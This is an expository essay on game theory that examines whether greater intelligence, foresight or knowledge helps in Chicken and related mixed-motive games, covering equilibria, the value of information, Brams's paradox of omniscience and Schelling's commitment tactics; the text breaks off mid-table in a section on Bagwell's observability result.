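# Whether greater intelligence helps in Chicken and other mixed-motive games, and what commitment does

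## The game of Chicken and the question about intelligence

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to yield, and both get their worst outcome if neither does. In the usual story, two drivers race toward each other along the middle of a road, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses face. If both go straight, they crash. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, Chicken is a model for disputes in which the parties can hurt each other only by hurting themselves, from two trucks on a narrow road to two states with nuclear weapons. Biologists call the same game Hawk-Dove and use it to study how animals compete for food and mates.

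A driver can win Chicken without being the better reasoner. Suppose he pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other driver. He can no longer swerve, so she had better swerve, however well she reasons, and he wins. He would win just as surely if she could see that he was too drunk to follow an argument. In chess and Go the better reasoner usually wins, and some critics think this makes those games misleading models of conflict. Whether better reasoning, prediction or knowledge helps in Chicken depends partly on what one means by "intelligence" and "winning".

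### Where the game comes from

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made an early comparison between the drivers and the nuclear powers in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*. He likened brinkmanship, the policy of the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles, to a sport he had heard was played by "youthful degenerates". Two very fast cars start toward each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line, and the driver who leaves the line first earns the other's contempt. Russell blamed both sides for playing at all. He thought a few rounds might pass without misfortune, but sooner or later neither government would be able to bear the other's contempt, and so neither would back down.

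The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was more interested in how a driver gets the right of way. Two drivers who meet in ordinary traffic both want to avoid a collision but disagree over who goes first, and a collision is often the only thing either can threaten. A driver makes this threat by visibly making himself unable to stop the car.

The example of throwing out the steering wheel comes from *On Escalation* (1965) by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, in a passage quoted in the Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* Kahn's "skillful" player gets into the car quite drunk, throws whisky bottles out of the window so that everybody notices, and wears very dark glasses. Once the car has reached high speed, he throws out the wheel. Kahn added that the other driver has to be watching and must not throw out a wheel at the same time.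 According to The New York Review of Books, Kahn defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", which the reviewer compared to the teenagers' game.

Psychologists soon had people play Chicken in the laboratory. *2 × 2 games played once*, a paper on such experiments, cites a 1966 study by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah for the use of Chicken as a model of strategic preemption, which means moving before the other side does. The paper also mentions a 1972 bibliography that already listed about 1,000 works on experimental games.

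### Payoffs and equilibria

Each driver's best outcome is to go straight while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. The payoffs can be any numbers that keep this order. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first driver's payoff and the second is the second driver's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
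| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A player's best response is the move with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In Chicken, each driver's best response is to do the opposite of the other. If the other driver goes straight, swerving has a payoff of −1 and going straight has a payoff of −10, so the best response is to swerve. If the other driver swerves, going straight has a payoff of 1 and swerving has a payoff of 0, so the best response is to go straight.

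A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two of the four cells are equilibria, the ones in which exactly one driver swerves. The crash is not an equilibrium, because either driver could have done 9 points better by swerving. The cell in which both swerve is also not an equilibrium, because either driver could have gained a point by going straight. The New Statesman reports that game theorists predicted both drivers would swerve, on the ground that humiliation is preferable to death. With these payoffs, a driver who believed that prediction would go straight, which would make it false.

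In the third equilibrium, both drivers use a mixed strategy, meaning they choose their moves at random with fixed probabilities. A driver has reason to choose at random only if both moves have the same average payoff, and this requirement determines the probabilities. Let p be the probability that the other driver goes straight.

- Swerving pays 0 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p, which averages −p.
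- Going straight pays 1 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, which averages (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p.

The two averages are equal when −p = 1 − 11p, which gives p = 1/10. The game is symmetric, so in this equilibrium each driver goes straight with probability 1/10 and has an expected payoff of −0.1. In 100 plays, on average, both drivers will swerve 81 times, only one will swerve 18 times, and they will crash once.

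If each driver loses c points in a crash instead of 10, the same steps give a probability of 1/c for going straight, an expected payoff of −1/c, and one crash in c² plays. A deadlier crash therefore makes the random equilibrium safer and slightly better for both drivers, as long as both calculate correctly and act on the result.

An equilibrium assumes that each player is right about the other's strategy. A more cautious standard is the security level, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the other does. Swerving never gives less than −1. Against an opponent who always goes straight, a driver who goes straight with probability q averages −1 − 9q, which is worse than −1 for any q above zero. The security level is therefore −1, the loser's payoff, and only a driver who always swerves can guarantee it. A driver who plays the random equilibrium goes straight one time in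 ten and averages −1.9 against an opponent who never swerves.

None of this determines who swerves. Suppose that the payoffs and both drivers' good reasoning are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Each driver can then find all three equilibria, but neither has any reason to expect the one that favors her. Schelling described the same difficulty in bargaining over a price. Each side's willingness to concede depends on whether it expects the other to concede, which depends in turn on what the other expects, and so on without end. Some outcome still occurs, and he suggested looking for its explanation in the players' tactics, since the logic of the situation does not determine it.

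### Zero-sum and mixed-motive games

In a zero-sum game, such as two-player chess or Go, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Schelling used the term "mixed-motive" because each player is both the other's partner and opponent, not because the players are unsure what they want. Chicken resembles a zero-sum game in that the payoffs add up to zero in three of its four cells. The exception is the crash, in which the drivers lose 20 points between them. Avoiding it is their only common interest, but it is also what each can threaten the other with.

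He illustrated the difference with Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, who are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is zero-sum. If both win by getting off at the same station, whichever it is, their interests coincide and the game is pure coordination. If both win only by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another, the game is mixed-motive.

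The version in which they prefer different stations is a Battle of the Sexes, a standard game about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Each player in that game does best by matching the other, whereas in Chicken each does best by doing the opposite. In both games a different equilibrium favors each player, so a player who can fix his move first, and show it, gets the equilibrium he prefers.

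In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player can cooperate or defect. Common payoffs are 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a player who defects against a cooperator, who gets 0. Both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate, but defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does. Correctly predicting the other's move therefore does not change a player's own move in a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does in Chicken.

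### Three abilities

One meaning of intelligence is the ability to work out best responses. This is easy in Chicken, because the table has only four cells and the hardest step is comparing −1 with −10. But a driver who always chooses the best response will swerve whenever she is convinced that the other driver will not, and an opponent who knows this can exploit it by trying to convince her.

Predicting what the other driver will do is a different ability. The table shows what a correct prediction is worth once his move is fixed. If he is going to go straight, a driver who predicts this and swerves scores 9 points more than if she also went straight. If he is going to swerve, she scores 1 point more by going straight than by swerving too. But he may also be predicting, and may choose his move according to what he thinks she will predict.

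Another ability is shaping what the other player expects or does, which Schelling considered the core of strategy. He defined strategic behavior as influencing another person's choice by affecting their expectations of how one will behave. Throwing out the wheel does this. It takes no difficult calculation, and the driver only needs to believe that his opponent can see him and would rather live. That belief can be wrong. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that the driver without a wheel crashes if the opponent is "crazy" and goes straight regardless. Suppose a sane opponent will throw out her own wheel if he does nothing. With the payoffs above, throwing his out first is then the better gamble as long as the chance of a crazy opponent is below 2 in 11.

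A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Kahn's driver has planned everything, including his drunkenness and the whisky bottles. A driver who is simply drunk has planned nothing, but he may have the same effect on anyone who sees him coming. In Schelling's example, a stranger comes to someone's door, demands $10 and threatens to stab himself if he is refused. Bloodshot eyes improve his chances of getting the money. People can also be less than rational in many ways, such as holding inconsistent values, calculating badly or failing to receive messages, and these may affect an opponent differently. For example, a driver who cannot hear threats is in a different position from one who hears them but misjudges the odds.

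The idea that intelligence always wins becomes true by definition if every successful tactic counts as intelligent, including the bloodshot eyes. Schelling noticed the same problem with the phrase "bargaining skill". The skillful do have the advantage if "skillful" only means that they won. But he thought that being more intelligent or better at debate is not always an advantage in bargaining, and often hurts the person who is. Treating the three abilities separately makes the idea testable, because one can then check whether each helps or hurts.

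### Two measures of success

"Winning" is ambiguous too. It may mean doing better than the opponent or doing better than one would have done with less ability. In a two-player zero-sum game these measures seldom conflict, because whatever one player gains the other loses. In Chicken they can. A driver who faces an opponent without a steering wheel reasons correctly and swerves, getting −1 while he gets 1. She has done worse than he has, but 9 points better than the −10 she would have got if she had been unable to work out her best response and gone straight.

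Schelling explicitly defined winning in a conflict as gaining by one's own values, which a player may do by accommodating the adversary. This choice of measure has large consequences in Chicken. Suppose that both drivers cared only about the difference between their payoffs. Both swerving would count as 0, going straight against a swerver as 2, swerving against a driver who goes straight as −2, and a crash as 0, since it hurts both equally. The game would then be zero-sum, and going straight would be the better move whatever the other driver did, so two such drivers would crash every time.

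A comparison with "less ability" also has to specify what the opponent knows. Suppose a capable driver is replaced by one who cannot work out a best response and always goes straight. If the opponent knows this and reasons well, she swerves and he gets 1. If she does not know it and keeps choosing at random, going straight one time in ten, he averages −0.1, the same as the capable driver's expected payoff in the random equilibrium. If she mistakes him for an ordinary careful driver who will give way, she goes straight and he gets −10.

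## What knowledge and foresight are worth in zero-sum games and in Chicken

In a two-player zero-sum game, better information cannot hurt the player who gets it, even if the opponent knows she has it. In Chicken, a driver who can foresee the other driver's move gains if the other driver doesn't know she can, but loses if he does. The minimax theorem explains the difference, because it holds for every finite two-player zero-sum game and has no equivalent in Chicken.

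### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. If Ann and Bob play a zero-sum game in which each has a finite number of moves, the game has a value, v. Ann has a strategy that earns her at least v on average whatever Bob does, and Bob has a strategy that holds her to at most v on average whatever she does. Either strategy may have to be mixed, meaning that the player chooses among moves at random. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match and pays him a dollar if they differ. Each can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing heads or tails with equal probability, so the value is 0.

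Bob can therefore hold Ann to exactly her security level, and they have nothing to bargain over. In Chicken, each driver's security level is −1, for a total of −2, but their payoffs add up to 0 in every outcome except the crash. Together the drivers can thus get 2 points more than they can guarantee separately, and most of the difficulty in Chicken is over who gets those points.

The theorem also implies that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. Suppose a zero-sum game has two equilibria, and Ann plays her part of one while Bob plays his part of the other. Her strategy earns her at least v and his holds her to at most v, so she gets exactly v and neither could do better by switching. The mismatched pair is therefore also an equilibrium, so Ann does not need to guess which equilibrium Bob has in mind.

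A player with an optimal strategy for a two-player zero-sum game can ignore the opponent's reasoning and still average at least the value of the game. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a chess or poker player has to take the opponent's reasoning into account to be successful. This is true of a player who wants to average more than the value by exploiting an opponent's mistakes, such as showing heads too often in matching pennies. It is also true of a player who cannot compute an optimal strategy, and no one can compute one for chess.

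Extra information cannot hurt Ann for much the same reason. Even if Bob knows that she has it, she can ignore it and play her old strategy, which earns at least v whatever he does. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, studied games in which the players may not know which payoff table they are playing. In one of their examples, Ann picks top or bottom, Bob picks left or right, and chance picks the table. In table A, Ann gets 1 at top left and nothing elsewhere. Table B is the same, except that she also gets 1 at bottom right.

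If the two tables are equally likely and neither player knows which one applies, the value to Ann is 1/3. If only Ann knows, she can play top in table A and bottom in table B, which averages 1/2 whichever side Bob picks. If both know, Bob always picks right in table A, so Ann gets nothing there. Table B is worth 1/2 to her, so her average is 1/4. This is less than she gets when neither player knows, but only because Bob also learns which table applies.

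Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, add the condition that the players must start from the same beliefs about what is uncertain. They found that even a small departure from shared beliefs, or from a zero-sum game, can give a player reason to refuse information.

### Changing one cell of Chicken

Chicken becomes a zero-sum game if the crash costs nothing.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
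|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Going straight is now better whatever the other driver does. A driver who goes straight gets 1 instead of 0 against a driver who swerves, and 0 instead of −1 against one who goes straight. Both therefore go straight, and the value of the game is 0. A driver who could see the other's move in advance would still go straight, so foresight is worth nothing to her.

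Foresight often helps a lot in other zero-sum games. If Ann can see Bob's coin in matching pennies, she wins a dollar every time. Bob gains nothing by finding out that she can see it, since she will match whichever side he shows.

If the −10s go back into the crash cell, the equilibrium strategies stop being interchangeable. If each driver aims for the equilibrium that favors him, both go straight and crash, although each has correctly identified an equilibrium and played his part in it.

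### Secret and known foresight

Suppose one driver can see what the other will do before she chooses, even if he chooses at random. He plays the random equilibrium, in which he goes straight one time in ten. Without foresight, she would average −0.1. With it, she goes straight when he swerves, getting 1 nine times in ten, and swerves when he goes straight, getting −1 one time in ten. Her average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and they never crash. His average falls from −0.1 to −0.8 because she no longer swerves when he does.

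Now suppose he knows she can foresee his move. If he swerves, she will go straight and he will get −1. If he goes straight, she will swerve and he will get 1. So he goes straight, and she gets −1, which is her security level. Without foresight, she would have done better on average in the random equilibrium.

He may believe that she can foresee his move when she can't. If he goes straight because of this belief, and she doesn't know he holds it and chooses at random, she averages −1.9.

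| Her average payoff | He goes straight one time in ten | He believes she has foresight and goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She has foresight | 0.8 | −1 |
| She has none and goes straight one time in ten | −0.1 | −1.9 |

In both columns, foresight raises her payoff by 0.9. His belief that she has foresight lowers it by 1.8, whether or not the belief is true. If she has foresight and he knows it, she is therefore 0.9 worse off than if she had none and he knew that. She does worst when he wrongly believes she has foresight.

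The pattern is the same whatever the penalty for crashing, though the numbers change. If each driver loses c points in a crash, secret foresight raises the payoff of the driver who has it by 1 − 1/c compared with the random equilibrium, and known foresight lowers it by the same amount.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to the usual way of showing that information can hurt, which is to compare the equilibria of two different games. When a player becomes better informed and everyone knows it, the other players' information changes too. He argued that the comparison should be made within one larger game of incomplete information, and proved that a player whose information alone improves cannot then be worse off in equilibrium. Comparing her payoffs within one column of the table above is similar, since the other player's beliefs stay the same.

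This settles what causes the harm, but it may not help the driver avoid it. A player who acquires a spy or a faster computer often cannot keep it secret, so when she gains information, her opponent's beliefs change too.

### When information hurts in other games

A person who faces only chance cannot lose by having better information. The statistician David Blackwell proved that adding noise to a signal never improves such a person's best average payoff. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, contrast this with competition between two manufacturers of the same product. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total number of units produced. If the manufacturers choose at the same time, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one sees the other's output before choosing, the first to move produces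 6 units and the second does best by producing 3. The price is then 3, so the first earns 18 and the second, who had more information, earns 9.

The better-informed manufacturer would like to convince her competitor that she will produce 4 units whatever she sees. But if she produced 4 after seeing her competitor produce 6, she would earn 8 instead of 9, so her competitor has no reason to believe her. As Bertschinger and colleagues put it, she "cannot credibly ignore" what she has learned. A driver in Chicken who is known to have foresight has the same problem.

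They also computed what happens when the second player sees the first move through a noisy channel. Slightly improving the channel sometimes hurt the second player and sometimes helped, depending on the kind of noise they started from. Their more general theorem, which also covers zero-sum games, is that almost any game allows some change that reduces a player's information and raises her payoff. This is consistent with Lehrer and Rosenberg's result because Bertschinger and colleagues measure information by a single number, such as the number of bits, and a channel can carry fewer bits that are more useful. In the example with two tables, by contrast, Ann learned something and lost nothing that she already knew.

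Formally, knowledge may be no different from having more options. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved that giving a player more information enlarges her set of strategies, and that any such enlargement can be described as more information. A driver without foresight can plan to swerve or to go straight. A driver with foresight can also plan to copy the other's move or to do the opposite. If the opponent knows she has these extra plans, he can go straight and count on her to do the opposite. He cannot count on this with a driver who has no steering wheel, because she is unable to swerve. Foresight that the opponent knows about can therefore hurt a driver for the same reason that having a steering wheel can.

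Information can also hurt everyone. Suppose two people take turns guessing the color of a card, each hearing the other's guess. If they guess the same color, each gets $2. If they guess different colors, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second person does best by guessing the opposite color, and each averages $3. When both have seen it, both name the true color and get $2 each. Bassan and colleagues found examples of almost every possible pattern of gains and losses from information, including cases where it helps only the player who does not receive it. They concluded that the effect depends on what players know about each other's knowledge.

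*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan et al., 2003) gives a condition under which more information helps everyone. The condition is that, given the players' information, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other they could reach. That combination is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium under poorer information gives any player more. For any set of possible payoffs without such a common best point, one can construct a game in which some player prefers poorer information. Chicken has no common best point, because each driver does best when the other swerves alone.

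An outsider's information can matter as much as a player's own. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied a "maven" who knows something relevant to a game but does not play it. They asked which outcomes the maven could make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. In Chicken, for example, a mechanic who knows that one car's steering has jammed could decide who wins by telling the other driver. The driver of the jammed car would pay the mechanic to do so.

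The better-informed player can also earn less than the other player even when no one exploits her. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, analyzed a game in which two players decide whether to invest. A player who does not invest gets 0. If both invest, each gets θ, a number that depends on economic conditions, and a player who invests alone gets θ − 1. Suppose θ is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. One player, the expert, knows θ, and the other, the novice, gets only a signal that is either good or bad. The signal is always bad when θ is −1, always good when θ is 2, and equally likely to be either when θ is 0.75.

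The game has only one equilibrium. The expert invests unless θ is −1, and the novice invests only after a good signal. They do equally well when θ is −1 or 2. When θ is 0.75, the expert invests but the novice joins her only half the time, so her average payoff is half of 0.75 plus half of −0.25, or 0.25. The novice never invests alone and averages half of 0.75, or 0.375. The novice does better because a good signal guarantees that the expert will invest, while the expert, who knows everything about the economy, can't tell whether the novice will invest when θ is 0.75.

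Awaya and Krishna proved that the same ranking can hold when θ varies continuously, but the ranking depends on the value of θ at which the novice's signal usually changes from bad to good. If that value is between 0.5 and 1, the expert invests too readily and does worse than the novice. If it is below 0.5, the expert is more cautious and does better. They note that they are comparing the two players with each other, not claiming that the expert would gain by knowing less.

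### Brams's paradox of omniscience

Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University, called the harm from having foresight that an opponent knows about the "paradox of omniscience". He considered games between an ordinary person and a superior being who always knows what the person will choose. In Chicken, a person who knows about this power goes straight, and the superior being has to swerve. Brams used such games to examine ideas about God. In *Superior Beings* (2007), he describes his game theory as "nonstandard" and the book as a work of philosophy that no experiment could test.

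In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams also counted the 2 × 2 games in which the paradox occurs. If each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst without ties, there are 78 different games, ignoring differences in labels. Six of them, including Chicken, are vulnerable to the paradox. In all six, neither player has a move that is better whatever the other does, and the ordinary player gets his best outcome if he knows that the other is omniscient, while the superior being gets a worse one. In two more games, the ordinary player comes out ahead but gets only his second-best outcome, even though both players would prefer another one.

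Six in 78 may understate how common the paradox is in games of conflict. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, note that 21 of the 78 games have an outcome that is best for both players. The paradox cannot occur in those, which leaves six in 57. But these are counts of types of games, so they are little evidence of how often people or states face each type.

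Brams and Kilgour also identified eight games in which good prediction helps both players. One of them has the following payoffs, where 4 is the best outcome and the opponent's rank comes first.

| | Predictor plays left | Predictor plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays top | 3, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Opponent plays bottom | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |

Without prediction, one of the players always has a reason to switch, so the game has no equilibrium unless they choose at random. Suppose the opponent knows the predictor will foresee his move and respond to it. If he plays top, she will play left and he will get 3. If he plays bottom, she will play right and he will get 1. He therefore plays top, and the predictor gets her best outcome.

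Known foresight has the same effect in this game as in Chicken. It lets the opponent choose between two outcomes, one for each of the predictor's best responses, and he takes the one he prefers. This is good for the predictor if she prefers the same outcome, but in Chicken she prefers the other one.

Foresight can also help a player who ends up with less than her opponent. The Battle of the Sexes meets Brams's conditions if both players rank going alone to the other's favorite event worst and going alone to their own favorite second worst. Suppose the man knows that the woman can predict his choice. He goes to his favorite event, and she joins him there, which is her second-best outcome. If the ranks are treated as payoffs, she gets 3 and he gets 4. In the random equilibrium each would average only 2.5, because they often end up at different events, so her foresight helps them both, though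 it helps him more.

Predictions are seldom perfect. Brams and Kilgour assume that the opponent knows the probability p that the prediction is correct, and that the predictor always acts on the prediction. By their method, with the usual payoffs for Chicken, the opponent averages p − 10(1 − p) if he goes straight and −p if he swerves, so he goes straight when p is above 5/6, about 83 percent. A predictor who is right 80 percent of the time therefore averages 0.8, because the opponent swerves, while one who is right 90 percent of the time averages −1.9, because the opponent goes straight.

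Part of this loss comes from assuming that she always acts on her prediction. Once her accuracy is high enough for him to go straight, she could ignore the prediction, always swerve and get −1. The accuracy needed for him to go straight rises with the penalty for crashing. If a crash loses him 100 points instead of 10, he must believe that she predicts correctly more than 98 percent of the time for going straight to be worth the risk.

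Brams proposed a solution, which he called the theory of moves. In it, the players' initial choices only determine where they start. They can then take turns changing their choices, and the game ends when the player whose turn it is prefers to stay. According to Macmillan Learning's *Theory of Moves*, the theory uses only sequences of definite moves, without mixed strategies or expected payoffs.

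Suppose both drivers start by swerving and he considers switching to straight. She could then switch to straight too, which would put them in the crash cell. He would switch back, because swerving alone is better than crashing, and she would make no further move, because she would have her best outcome. He can foresee this, so he does not switch in the first place. A driver who starts by going straight while the other swerves ends up swerving alone by the same steps. Both drivers therefore start by swerving and stay there, even if one is omniscient and the other knows it.

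The problem with her threat is that it takes both players into the crash cell and out again. This makes sense in a strike, where a union and an employer can both stand firm for a week before one gives in, but drivers whose cars have collided can't take another turn. Brams himself found that moves may not remove a second paradox of omniscience, which can arise in six games.

The philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games", where the players choose only once, and that omniscience is not the only divine property that can be a disadvantage in them. He seems to be right about the single choice, because the theory of moves gives the players a different game, and a superior being who has to play the original one still swerves.

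Jordan thinks omniscience can also help. He discusses a "paradox of altruism", in which players who each try to get the best outcome for the others produce a worse outcome for everyone. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, two altruists may each go to the event that the other prefers and spend the evening apart. An omniscient player could not make this mistake, because she would know where the other was going.

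### Agent simulates predictor

Decision theorists have a similar problem about computing power, called "agent simulates predictor". It is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if he expects an agent to take that box alone and leave an open box that holds $1,000. In this version the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can simulate him. She works out what is in the closed box and takes both boxes, since her choice can no longer change the contents. The predictor cannot simulate her, but he can work out by general reasoning that she will take both, so he leaves the closed box empty and she gets $1,000. An agent who cannot simulate him and takes only the closed box can get $1 million.

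The online post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a related game from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, who credit it to Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is an agent who can fully simulate the other, a human. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, since a dollar is better than nothing. He writes 9 and gets $9, and the agent gets $1.

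Several readers replied that, despite the post's title, the game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who knows that the other will be greedy does best to give way. Others disagreed about whether the human had committed himself to anything. He had only chosen a number, but the agent foresaw that choice, and one reader pointed out that the result would be the same if the human showed the agent his number and left the room.

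If eyesight would do as well as a simulation, computing power can hardly be the whole problem. One way to test this is to keep the agent's foresight the same and change how she uses it. Suppose the human knows the rule she follows and writes whatever number is best for him.

| The agent's rule | The human writes | The agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Make the best response to the number she foresees | 9 | $1 |
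| Write 5 whatever she foresees | 5 | $5 |
| Take the rest if he writes 5 or less, and otherwise write 5 | 5 | $5 |
| Write 9 whatever she foresees | 1 | $9 |

Her foresight is perfect in every row, but her payoff ranges from $1 to $9. She gets less when the other player can count on her to always make the best response. Foresight can still be useful under a different rule. If the human has never heard of her and writes 3, taking the rest gets her $7, while always writing 5 gets her $5.

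The other rules can leave her worse off, because some people will write 9 whatever she does. Against them, an agent who insists on 5 gets nothing instead of $1. In Chicken, insisting can do her much more harm, because a driver who goes straight whatever she foresees will crash into anyone who never swerves. If the other drivers know her rule, she faces the same gamble as a driver who throws out his steering wheel first. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of meeting someone who never swerves is below 2 in 11.

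The agent's best choice also depends on whether her rule affects what the human writes. In the original story he does not know her rule. He has only heard that she predicts well, and he assumes she will give way. If he would have written 9 whatever her rule was, she should write 1, and a more stubborn agent would have lost the dollar. One reader of the post compared this to a rock resting on the gas pedal, which would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Another replied that the rock's advantage is that it has nothing to lose, not that it is stupid. Either way, a driver who foresees that the rock will not turn should swerve, since her stubbornness cannot influence it.

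## How one player gains by commitment, threats and promises

A car with a rock on the gas pedal and nobody at the wheel wins at Chicken because it can't swerve. A driver can gain the same advantage by putting the rock there himself and climbing into the back seat. He uses his abilities to make himself unable to yield. For now, we assume that only one driver can do this, because if both could, they might both do it at once and crash.

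Schelling built his theory of bargaining on tactics of this kind. According to Fontaine, when Schelling turned to bargaining in the mid-1950s, American policy discussions centered on how to demonstrate the country's commitment to the "free world". Schelling argued that one demonstrates commitment by restricting one's own options.

### Giving up options

In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer wants a house for $16,000, and the seller knows it is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer can say he will never pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

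Schelling described such a move as a visible and irreversible reduction of some of one's own payoffs. Suppose a driver in Chicken arranges to lose 10 points if he swerves. Swerving now gives him −10 or −11, depending on what the other driver does, while going straight still gives him 1 or −10, so going straight is better in either case. The penalty must exceed 9 points, because with a smaller one he would still rather swerve than crash. The penalty lowers two of his payoffs and raises none, yet he can now expect 1 instead of the −0.1 he would average in the random equilibrium.

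The driver gains by commitment only because his opponent considers the driver's options before deciding what to do. A person who faces only chance can never gain this way, because chance events such as the weather don't depend on his options.

Simple weakness can have the same effect. Schelling observed that a government that cannot collect taxes may receive foreign aid that a competent government would not. He compared this with a tactic that the economist Arthur Smithies called "coercive deficiency", in which an agency deliberately spends its annual budget so early in the year that nobody can refuse it more money.

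### What a commitment needs

The teaching page *Strategic moves and commitment* says that a commitment must be observable and irreversible. An example from Schelling shows that such a commitment can still fail if the other side commits first. In 1957, striking Japanese railway workers stopped trains by sitting down on the tracks. Schelling worked out that an engineer could respond by setting the throttle to slow forward, conspicuously climbing down from the cab, walking through the station, and getting back on when the engine caught up with him. The strikers would then have to move. But they could defeat him by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, as long as they told him before he left the cab.

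The commitment has to be binding. An engineer who stays in the cab can still brake, and the strikers know it. The house buyer's bet may not bind him either, because the seller can pay the third party to cancel it. Schelling suggested betting with many people, to make it too expensive for the seller to negotiate with them all.

For a commitment to work, the other player has to see it. Telling someone over the telephone that one has a loaded gun does not prove it. People can also avoid seeing a commitment on purpose. A motorist who avoids looking at the traffic policeman and takes a right of way he doesn't deserve may only seem stupid, but he would get a ticket if he had looked and disobeyed. Refusing to look protects a player only if the other player knows about it in advance. If the strikers have their eyes shut and the engineer doesn't realize it, he will climb down anyway.

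The other player also has to see the commitment in time. Schelling noted that some police officers carry numbered tickets that they cannot erase, and write down the license number before speaking to the driver. By the time the driver can threaten the officer, the officer can no longer let him off.

For a commitment to work, the other player must still be able to yield, which strikers locked to the rails can't do. Schelling cited the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which is based on the idea that the two parties to an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different times. A player who commits wants the other to have the last chance and to know it.

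Finally, the other player has to want to avoid the threatened outcome. If the strikers would welcome martyrdom, the engineer's commitment won't get them off the tracks, and the train will run them over.

If a driver's commitment in Chicken turns out not to be binding, he can still swerve, but if any of the other four conditions fails, he crashes. As before, committing is better than swerving only if the other driver yields more than 9 times in 11, or about 82 percent. Even if each of the four conditions independently has a 95 percent chance of holding, all four hold only 81 percent of the time, so he should swerve.

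### The leader's advantage

In game theory, the leader is the player who commits first, and the follower is the one who sees the commitment and responds. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) analyzes games in which the leader can commit to any strategy, including a mixed one, and the follower always makes a best response. Leaving aside complications when several responses are equally good, the leader gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. This is mainly because he can commit to his part of whichever equilibrium he likes best, and the follower's part is then a best response.

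Suppose the leader in Chicken commits to going straight with probability q. The follower swerves if q is above 1/10, the probability of going straight in the random equilibrium. The leader's average payoff is then q, which is highest when q is 1. He therefore gains nothing by leaving his move to chance, provided the follower is certain to respond correctly.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that if a leader's best commitment is a single move, that move and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium, except in games with certain kinds of ties. If they didn't, the leader could do better by sometimes playing another move, but too rarely to change the follower's response. In Chicken, this means that the leader still prefers to go straight once the other driver has swerved, so he needs the commitment only while she is deciding.

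In other games the best commitment is mixed. The following example is Schelling's, with the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Leader plays bottom | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The leader is better off playing bottom whatever the follower does. If he cannot commit, she expects him to play bottom and plays right, and both get 2. He also gets 2 if he commits to either move with certainty, because she answers top with left and bottom with right. But if he commits to playing bottom with a probability just under 60 percent, she averages slightly more from left than from right, so she plays left and he averages almost 2.6.

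This takes more skill than throwing out a steering wheel in Chicken, where even a player unable to think could lead. The leader has to calculate the right odds and bind himself to them, because once the follower has played left, he would rather play bottom for certain. The follower also has to see the odds without seeing the result of the draw.

### When the follower may be mistaken

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the leader can lose its advantage if the follower's observation of its choice is even slightly unreliable. The two manufacturers described earlier show why. To keep the example small, suppose that the leader can produce only 4 or 6 units and the follower only 3 or 4. The leader's earnings are listed first.

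| | Follower produces 3 | Follower produces 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |
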